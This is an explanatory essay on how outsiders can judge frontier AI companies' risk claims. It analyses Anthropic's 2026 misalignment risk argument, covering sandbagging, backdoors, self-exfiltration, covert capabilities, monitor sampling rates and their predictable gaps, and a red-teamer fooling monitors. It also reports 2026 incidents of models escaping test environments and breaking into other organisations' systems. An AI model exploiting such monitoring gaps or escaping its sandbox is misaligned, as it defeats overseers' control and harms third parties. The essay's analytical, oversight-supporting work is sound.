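# How outsiders can judge frontier AI risk claims without a lab's access

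## What outsiders can see, and why judging experts is hard

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, build them and produce most of the evidence about how dangerous they are. Regulators, academics and journalists have to decide how much to trust that evidence, usually without being able to build a frontier model or look inside one.

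A risk claim is an AI company's statement about how likely or how severe harm from its models is. A company might claim that a risk is low ("this model gives no real help to someone making a biological weapon") or high ("our next model could break into most corporate networks"). Companies make their most detailed claims in two kinds of document. One is a system card, which is released with a model and describes the company's tests and safeguards. The other is a risk report, which gives the company's argument and evidence that a particular risk is at a stated level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers have adopted such documentation unevenly, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

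Much of the evidence in these documents comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. If that effort is weak, a capable model can look harmless. Scores can also depend on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour.

### Who the outsiders are

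An outsider is anyone without an employee's access to the company's models, data and staff. That covers people with very different powers.

Regulators can demand documents, and in some places can sue a company that withholds them, but only as far as the law allows. Even when they have more power than other outsiders to obtain information, they are often less free to share it. Under California's frontier AI law, for instance, companies send certain risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the office has no right to test a model, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

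Academics can run experiments on any model that a company offers to the public, and publish their methods so that other people can repeat the work. For questions they cannot answer by testing the public model, they need structured access, which means controlled access to a model or to company information that the company keeps in its possession. Structured access comes in several levels. Academics cannot force a company to hand anything over, and the company usually decides who gets which level.

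Journalists can publish quickly, and employees sometimes give them documents that no law would have made public. Few journalists can run a serious evaluation, so they rely most heavily on other people's technical judgement. Some of that judgement comes from outside reviewers, organisations that examine a company's risk claims without being part of the company, though the company sometimes pays them.

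### What stays inside the company

A lab's staff can see models the company has not released, and may have worked with a stronger model for months while the public debate is still about the previous one. They also know what data and methods went into training, and how colleagues use the models internally, for example to write code or run experiments. They have the full test records, including failed runs and dropped evaluations, while outsiders see a summary.

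Outsiders can also count AI incidents, but only those that companies disclose. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists several from 2026. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

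### What companies must disclose

Legislators have closed some of this gap. The main example is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 and archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

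A large developer must also publish summaries of each new model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party involvement. It can include these in a system card. This requirement does not cover training data or methods. It applies once the developer deploys the model, meaning makes it available to someone else, so a company need not publish a report on a model it uses only in-house. The company reports risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services in a confidential summary, by default every three months. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

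The incident reporting rules in California's SB 53 are narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and any member of the public can report one too. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A model that escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might well fall outside the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted it tougher after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

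New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its disclosure duties bind no one as of December 2026. The publication rules in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) follow California's almost word for word, though developers must describe their practices "in detail". The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a much shorter deadline than California's. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* sets out penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

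Developers can voluntarily use the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a risk framework and a report on each covered model. They publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Act as adopted lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026.

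The US federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino, each company promises to set up internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

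*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Since they report to the board committee, outsiders may learn that an audit took place without learning what it found.

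The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the signatories did not define the qualifications or independence they require, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the point still stands because anyone can check it against the accord's two pages of text.

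### Claims can be wrong in both directions

Both state laws bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. As worded, the ban covers statements that exaggerate the risk as well as those that understate it, and a company can have reason to do either.

AI companies have the strongest incentive to understate risk just before a release, when finding that a model is dangerous can mean delay, costly safeguards or a product that refuses more requests, while a competitor releases its own. They also have less obvious incentives to overstate risk. Investors may read "too dangerous to release" as "far ahead of everyone else", and lawmakers who believe the models are extremely powerful may write rules that only rich incumbents can afford. A company may also overstate risk without meaning to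 mislead, if it cannot rule out a dangerous capability and treats the model as though it had one.

An outsider cannot discount every claim by a fixed amount. Discounting a company's reassuring statements corrects for its motive to understate risk but not for its motive to exaggerate it, and the same company may have both motives in the same month.

### The novice and the two experts

*Experts*, by the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), studies a general form of this difficulty. A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none solid enough to judge the experts by, and no time to become an expert. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to believe one over the other.

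A journalist covering AI fits the description, but a professor of machine learning doesn't quite, having the training but not the evidence. The professor is more like the juror in Goldman's comparison. The juror did not see the crime and must choose between two eyewitnesses, but can still find out whether each was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. In frontier AI, most of the people who have seen the evidence firsthand work for the company.

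Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A 2024 reply, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, casts doubt on whether such methods reliably take a novice from uncertainty to a better justified judgement. All five are hard to apply to frontier AI because so many of the people who know the subject work for the companies or depend on them for access, funding or future jobs.

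Experts' interests are the easiest evidence to look up. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. That gap does not prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund studies of their better drugs, but the sponsor is still useful evidence. Goldman's rule works best when only one of the two experts has a reason to distort the truth. If both do, knowing their interests gives little help in choosing between them. Statements against interest still deserve extra weight, as when a company reports its own model's break-in. But when incentives run both ways, such statements can be hard to identify, because an alarming announcement may be a damaging admission or good advertising.

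Counting heads looks like a way round individual bias. Goldman shows when it fails, using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write H for the claim, and X and Y for the events that two experts each endorse it. The ratio for both endorsements together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The left-hand bracket measures what the novice learns from the first expert alone, and the right-hand bracket measures what the second expert adds. If the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and the second endorsement adds no evidence.

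Suppose each expert endorses a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, and a novice starts out 50% confident that the claim is true. One endorsement is twice as likely if the claim is true, so it should raise the novice's confidence to 67%. Two endorsements that are independent, given whether the claim is true, are four times as likely if it is true, so they should raise it to 80%. If the second expert merely repeats the first, the novice should stay at 67%, no matter how many others do the same.

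In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes this general principle, arguing that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption, but agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. This warning applies strongly to AI, where ten researchers who have all read the same system card may provide little more evidence than one. To add something, the tenth researcher needs to reach the conclusion separately, such as through another experiment, or at least make a serious attempt to find flaws in the company's reasoning. There may also be little agreement to count, since Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" about frontier AI.

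That also weakens credentials. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of agreement, in which established authorities certify that someone has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. When a field has few settled methods, those authorities have little to certify. The most impressive line on a CV is often a job at a frontier company, which makes the company the certifying authority. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports questions about both the state of the reviewers' science and their independence. California has begun to respond with laws in 2026 that set what the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

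Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence for judging experts, because a statement that only experts can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. In 2001 few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. A novice can tell that someone who keeps getting such questions right has some special way of knowing, even without understanding the method. Predictions about what AI models will be able to do can be checked this way, often within a year, but most claims about catastrophe cannot. Whether the chance of disaster from a model is 1% or 5%, the most likely outcome is no disaster, so a careless company will probably end the year with the same clean record as a careful one. Some of the outcomes that would distinguish them, such as near misses during internal use, are known only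 to the company.

A novice usually cannot judge an expert's technical premises, or how strongly they support the conclusion, but Goldman suggests judging the experts indirectly by watching them debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more, though a quick and polished manner proves little. Secrecy makes this test unreliable in frontier AI. An outside critic cannot rebut test records that the company has not shown, while the company can answer the critic with evidence nobody else can examine. The company may therefore appear to win the debate whether or not it is right.

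Outsiders can still check some premises in a company's argument that are neither technical nor secret. These include whether the company tested the model it released or an earlier version, whether it changed a threshold from one version of its framework to the next, and whether the conclusion in the report's summary is stronger than the one in the body.

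## Taking a published risk claim apart

Most coverage of Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report focused on a one-word change. The company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low" from "very low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model is misaligned, roughly, if it reasons or acts in ways that a reasonable and fully informed person would find unethical, illegal or contrary to the principles its developer set.

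Before deciding whether to believe "low", an outsider needs to know what the word applies to and what it depends on. A reader can work out most of that from the document itself, in five steps:

1. Write the claim as a single sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. List the premises and sort them by kind.
3. Mark each premise as checkable from public material, checkable with access, or a matter of judgement.
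4. Work out how the premises combine, and which of them the conclusion cannot do without.
5. Examine the evidence for those premises first.

### A sentence that could be false

The claim "the risk is low" is too vague for any event to show it wrong. The reader has to fill in which models and which harm it covers, as of what date, how low the risk is, and compared with what.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) mainly concerns Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which is slightly more capable overall and which Anthropic uses internally but does not plan to release. The assessment describes the situation on 15 July 2026, a month before publication. Anthropic released Opus 5 after 15 July, so the rating does not apply to it.

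The harm is also narrower than the word "misalignment" suggests. Anthropic asks whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation would use it to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Sloppy code and honest mistakes do not count as tampering. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model could hold back effort on safety research across the board (known as sandbagging), or sabotage particular pieces of it. It could plant backdoors in code or poison the training data of future models. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running undetected on Anthropic's own. It could also undermine research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

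That last exclusion is open to dispute. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the failures at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face hack mostly involved incidental harm, done by models pursuing some other goal, and that a threat model built around intentional harm misses such cases. A reader who agrees can accept Anthropic's conclusion and still think the company's models are risky.

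"Low" is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't strictly define how it differs from "very low" or "medium". Two readers could both agree with Anthropic that the risk is "low" even if one takes that to mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe per year and the other takes it to mean 1 in 20, which is 50 times higher.

Anthropic considers both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add when competitors have similar ones. The added risk can be small even when the absolute risk is large. The comparison with February is also looser than the headlines implied. The corresponding section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from that month is titled "Sabotage" and relies on a differently organised set of claims. thezvi recognised the eight pathways from earlier documents, so the two ratings probably cover similar ground, but they don't measure the same quantity.

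With the blanks filled in, the claim might read, "On 15 July 2026, with Anthropic's safeguards in place, the yearly chance that Mythos 5 or Model 2 would help cause a catastrophe by acting against its overseers was below X." Anthropic reasons about expected harm (probability times severity), but a plain probability is easier to argue about. The reader has to choose X, ideally before looking at the evidence.

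### Sorting the premises

Most premises in a risk report answer one of six questions:

- Ability: what can the model do?
- Tendency: what will it do, given the chance?
- Safeguards: what would stop it or catch it?
- Exposure: who uses it, how often, and with access to what?
- Compliance: does the company actually do what it describes?
- Forecast: will the other answers still hold later on?

The sorting is useful because each kind needs different evidence. One successful demonstration refutes the claim that a model cannot do something, but a failed attempt proves little unless the testers tried hard. Tendencies are measured as rates, so testing for them takes many runs. Evidence about exposure comes from company records, which outsiders usually don't have.

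Compliance is the easiest premise to overlook, since companies rarely list it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026. Someone who carefully studied the classifiers' accuracy during those eleven months could still have misjudged how much protection they provided. In the same section, Anthropic revised a February rating from "very low" to "low".

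The marks in step 3 show where the effort should go. A reader can check a premise marked "public" right away. A premise marked "access" is a question for a regulator or an outside reviewer. Even full access would not settle a premise marked "judgement", so it is useful to find out whether well-informed people disagree about it, and why.

### How Anthropic's eight claims combine

Anthropic starts from the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards fail to prevent. It then sets aside two parts of that total: harm through some pathway not on its list, and harm from misalignment that a person or an AI engineered on purpose. It argues separately that these are small. The remainder divides into three:

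- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists
- unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs and ought to show up in testing
- unknown misalignment that is severe but context-dependent, so that it appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss

For each of the three,

risk = (probability that it exists) × (expected harm if it does) × (share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

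As thezvi notes, all this is an accounting identity, true by definition, so any disagreement has to be about the values. Anthropic supports those values with the eight numbered claims, which the table paraphrases. Anthropic did not do the sorting in the other two columns.

| Claim | Kind of premise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models probably lack strong covert capabilities | Ability | With access, since Model 2 is internal |
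| 2. Known misalignment will do little expected harm | Tendency | Partly from public incident reports |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Tendency | With access, plus judgement |
| 4. Severe misalignment limited to certain contexts will do little expected harm | Tendency, ability | Mostly judgement |
| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards, exposure, compliance | With access |
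| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards | Judgement |
| 7. The eight pathways cover enough | Forecast | Judgement, though anyone can propose a ninth |
| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses low risk | Exposure, safeguards | With access, plus judgement |

Each term in the formula depends on different claims. Anthropic has seen examples of known misalignment, so the argument that its risk is low has to rely on low harm (Claim 2) and safeguards (Claim 5). For context-dependent misalignment, the argument relies on Claims 4 and 5. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic does not argue that the harm would be small, and it has only modest confidence in stopping it (Claim 6), so the argument depends almost entirely on Claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

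### The premises that carry the conclusion

Most of the other claims depend on Claim 1, although it does not appear in the formula. It concerns covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to evaluate and control it. Anthropic often argues that a problem is unlikely because nobody has seen signs of it, but this argument works only if models are bad at hiding the signs. The company acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and it lists this possibility first among its limitations.

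The risk estimate depends heavily on the assumption that models are not good at hiding misalignment, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1%, and safeguards would fail to prevent 40% of the resulting harm. The expected harm is then 0.4% of the potential harm. If models are in fact good at hiding, a misaligned model could have passed the same tests, so the chance might be 10% instead. Safeguards that work by watching the model would also do worse, and might miss 90% of the harm. The expected harm would then be 9% of the potential harm, more than twenty times higher, because the false assumption made both numbers too low.

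Anthropic supports Claim 1 with evidence that its models are bad at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only at selected moments. This is relevant, but it comes from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise an evaluation and underperform. While raising the same problem, thezvi finds some reassurance in evidence from inside the models and thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now.

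Claim 3 is less well supported than it looks. Anthropic offers four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, the particular training used for the current models, and its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations that look for misaligned behaviour. It rates the conclusion "unlikely" based on the first and last, "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. Combining evidence can justify a stronger rating, but only to the extent that the lines are independent, just as a second expert who copies the first adds nothing. If each line alone tripled the odds of the claim, four independent lines would multiply the odds by 81, while four that all depended on a single assumption would only triple them.

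Anthropic's four lie somewhere in between. The first and last both assume that the company would have noticed any pervasive misalignment. This assumption predates the August report. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discusses an April assessment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in which the company argued that its tests would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model.

Anthropic learned of the Claude models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests only through a retrospective search, which according to thezvi it began after the events at OpenAI. This is fair but not decisive evidence against the assumption that Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour. The models were in an outside partner's test environment and had been told that they were in a simulation, whereas Anthropic's claims about catching misbehaviour mostly concern its monitoring of internal use.

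Monitoring is the main support for Claim 5. For harms that can still be reversed, Anthropic reasons in four steps: a model trying to cause a catastrophe would have to make many attempts, many of those attempts would happen where monitors can see them, the monitors would flag at least one, and staff would then act. The August report contains figures that bear on the second step. One monitor reads all the relevant output from the most common agent tools. It samples 5% of some other traffic, and the rate falls to 0.2% for certain other internal traffic. If a model made ten attempts and monitors sampled at random, the chance that they would look at any of the ten would be about 40% at the 5% rate and 2% at the 0.2% rate. Anthropic also concedes that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps, so the sampling may not be random with respect to the model's attempts.

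A monitor can also miss an attempt that it checks. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. Staff review around 50 cases a week by hand. Someone with access can test details like these. A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR (2026) concludes that this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempts almost immediately.

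An outsider can spot two of the weak points without access. Claim 7 depends on the list of eight pathways being good enough. Anthropic designed its defences with those pathways in mind, so showing that they work against them gives limited evidence about a pathway nobody thought of. Claim 8 rates one part of the total risk as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so, as thezvi observes, the overall rating has to be at least "low" whatever the other claims establish. Yet Anthropic writes that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", and that it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic therefore added the published rating as a margin for error rather than deriving it directly from the argument, and an outsider cannot tell how large a margin was needed.

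METR staff have since written a review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

### What to look for in the evidence

A count of incidents means little until the reader knows how many chances the models had, so a missing denominator is a good first thing to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three break-ins, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a far higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government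 body, gave Mythos 5 a hacking challenge, and in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

These rates can both be correct because they cover different sets of runs. The institute ran one model on one challenge with internet access deliberately switched on. The larger set might include many runs in which the model never had a reason to leave the test environment. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said Anthropic had not fully explained which models, time period and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered.

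The letter also asked whether there had been any incidents besides the three, and there had. Anthropic later found transcripts that its first scan had missed, including one of a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Anthropic deserves credit for the wider search, but "four in 481 million" would be a poor estimate of how often Claude misbehaves. Anthropic included most of those transcripts to make sure it had missed nothing, and many could never have produced a break-in. The most informative denominator is the number of runs in which the model had both the means and some reason to do what is being measured.

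A second problem to look for is weak elicitation, which matters most when the company claims that a model cannot do something. A reader should expect the company to report how many attempts the model got, which tools it had, and whether the testers had switched off the safeguards that make it refuse. Weak elicitation weakens a claim that a model is dangerous less, since stronger elicitation would only make the model look more capable.

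Outsiders can take this checklist from STREAM, a reporting standard for the evaluations that companies describe in documents such as system cards. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Under STREAM, a company should disclose enough for readers to judge a test's rigour, including how the test relates to a real threat, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model and humans performed on the same task, and how the company got from the score to its conclusion. The standard was written for chemical and biological evaluations, but most of the questions also apply to other risks. They are harder to apply to Anthropic's misalignment section, where several premises have no score to report.

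The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power and effects after release. In the December 2025 edition the average was around 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and the large frontier developers were mostly in the middle. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score does not show that its models are safe, and a company could score well while leaving out the one test result that matters. The index is more useful as a guide to what companies normally leave out. If hardly any company discloses a certain kind of information, its absence from one report gives little reason for suspicion, but if most competitors disclose it, the reader should ask why this company didn't.

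Changed thresholds are easy to find in this case, because the contents page of the August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to reword a threshold, such as earlier wording that was vague or caught harmless models. The test is whether some model would have crossed the old threshold but stays below the new one. According to thezvi, the new wording on biological weapons covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, which is a reasonable main concern but leaves out other routes to the same weapon. On automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold.

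Selective results are harder to detect because readers can't see what was left out, but dates can help. The UK institute published its account of the Mythos 5 incident on 4 August, ten days before the Risk Report came out. Anthropic's own analysis appeared on 23 October. When the company claimed in August that known misalignment would do little expected harm (Claim 2), it had not yet examined the transcripts from one of the most relevant cases on record. Anthropic disclosed that it hadn't examined them, so a reader who noticed could treat the claim as provisional.

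### "True" and "supported" are separate verdicts

In May 2026, METR published a review that shows why an outsider should give two verdicts on a claim. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, where the company claimed there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field.

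Anthropic could no longer learn much from its usual tests of autonomy because the models were scoring near the top on most of them, so it relied instead on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

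METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at "none". The most sceptical answer available to staff was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Five of the 16 participants initially chose another answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic considered that this person "was clearly answering something different" and in effect counted the missing answer as a no. METR's correction is that, after follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not directly answer.

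The missing answer is the easiest flaw to quote, but the answer options were a bigger problem. Even if all 16 people had chosen "unlikely" from the start, each could still have seen a 40% chance, which nobody would call very low. METR rated this as a significant issue and the sample size as a minor one. It also criticised Anthropic for following up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Rechecking only those answers can only move the total towards lower risk, even without any pressure, and METR had no reason to think there was much. The survey's wording also favoured lower-risk answers. Its introduction described it as a main input for ruling the capability in or out, and the crucial table was about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

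The reasoning also had a gap. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research, but progress might still speed up enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and humans only chose the direction. METR was therefore uncertain whether ruling out full automation was enough to call the risk low.

METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. METR published two versions of its review, and wrote the second expecting Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer. The corrections resolved METR's objection to how Anthropic had presented the evidence, but not the significant issues with the reasoning.

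METR confirmed Anthropic's claim but found the evidence inadequate, so a headline reporting only one of these findings would have been accurate but misleading. METR gives separate marks for the rigour of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and its own agreement with the claim.

The distinction matters most for the next model. With "below 50%" as the lowest option and follow-up for the higher answers, the survey might well have produced the same "none" even if Opus 4.6 had been considerably more capable, which would put its likelihood ratio close to 1. According to METR, the conclusion about Opus 4.6 was right, but a company that reused the method on a stronger model could get the same reassuring result and be wrong.

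### What people report about their own work

METR also doubted whether staff can judge such things accurately, because of a randomised trial it ran in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it.

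The result is out of date as a measure of AI's usefulness because the tools date from early 2025. The developers also knew their projects unusually well. METR began a larger replication, which had around 40 developers by late 2025, but some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI, so they avoided the study or kept those tasks out of it. This removed tasks on which AI probably helped most. METR reported in early 2026 that the raw results now pointed towards a speed-up and probably understated it.

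The finding that people's impressions differed from the measurements has held up better. People who had just finished the work, with no obvious motive to mislead, were wrong about whether a tool had helped or hindered them. An outsider should therefore be wary of any premise supported only by staff's impressions that a model is very useful, or not useful enough to worry about.

We can't tell from the trial which way to correct such reports. The developers in it overestimated AI. If Anthropic's staff had done the same, their answers would have made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was, and the company's reassuring conclusion would have been safer than it seemed. But staff had to predict how a model would perform with better software around it, which is harder than reporting past experience. METR especially doubted that people could do this for a model they had spent little time with. The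 solution is to measure that performance, and where a company has only a survey, the reader should mark the premise as judgement.

### Errors of scope

A claim can be true and well supported but still not answer the reader's question. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a system, or a simplified version of it, and draws a conclusion about the whole. They argue that risk comes from the combination of a company's digital systems, its computing hardware and how it governs itself, so even a rigorous evaluation of a single model cannot establish how risky the company is.

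One such mistake is to check only the most visible model. Harm can also begin with a model that is never released, and several of the eight pathways, such as sabotaging safety research, would be easiest for that kind of model. Anthropic avoided this mistake by including Model 2. An outsider would make it by judging the August claim after testing only the company's public models.

An assessment may also cover a configuration that has since changed. Between an assessment and its publication, a company may retrain the model, connect it to new tools, or alter the filters around it. Companies' internal reviews can have the same problem. Anthropic now reviews a new model before letting its own staff use it widely, but most or all of the evidence comes from earlier versions of that model because the final one has only just been finished. The eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers on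 contractor chats were a related failure, since the safeguard that had been tested was not running on those chats.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true. An outsider can apply this without a company's agreement by writing down, next to the sentence from step 1, what would cancel it: a more capable model in internal use, a change to the monitoring, wider access for the models, or an incident that the company has not yet examined. The August claim already needed rechecking on the day it came out, because Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts from the UK institute.

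## Testing a claim from outside the company

An outsider can test the premises marked "public". Someone who doubts that a model refuses to help with weapons, or that its agents follow instructions, can buy access and check for themselves.

Testing a public model gives direct evidence about the product people use, including its filters, but only indirect evidence about the model underneath those filters or any stronger model the company keeps in-house.

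Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, allow much more thorough testing. Testers can retrain such a model so that it stops refusing requests, study its internal activity, and keep a copy that no company can change between tests. The results apply only to the model tested, but outsiders can use them to check the common argument that a company's model adds little risk because similar abilities are already freely available.

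Tests with human volunteers measure whether access to a model makes people better at a task. The tester gives the model to a random half of the volunteers and compares how the two halves perform. For claims about misuse, these tests come closest to the harm people worry about, but they are slow and expensive.

### Successes are stronger evidence than failures

A model that completes a task without cheating has the ability, but if it fails, the tester may just have set it up badly. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September 2026, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark ran its own tests. According to Fortune (2026), Astra scored 99.9% with a powerful harness (the tools a model can use to complete tasks) but 63% with the benchmark's standard one. An outsider with only the standard harness would have badly underestimated the model.

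Alarming claims are easier to confirm than to refute. If a company says its model can break into corporate networks, an outsider can confirm the claim by reproducing the break-in. A failed attempt doesn't refute it, because the outsider may have had worse tools or a weaker version of the model.

Evidence that AI fails at a task also goes out of date. The Remote Labor Index uses human judges to decide whether an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, about six times the original figure. At METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities are improving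 rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose an outsider runs a test 300 times and the model never misbehaves. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n, provided the runs are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

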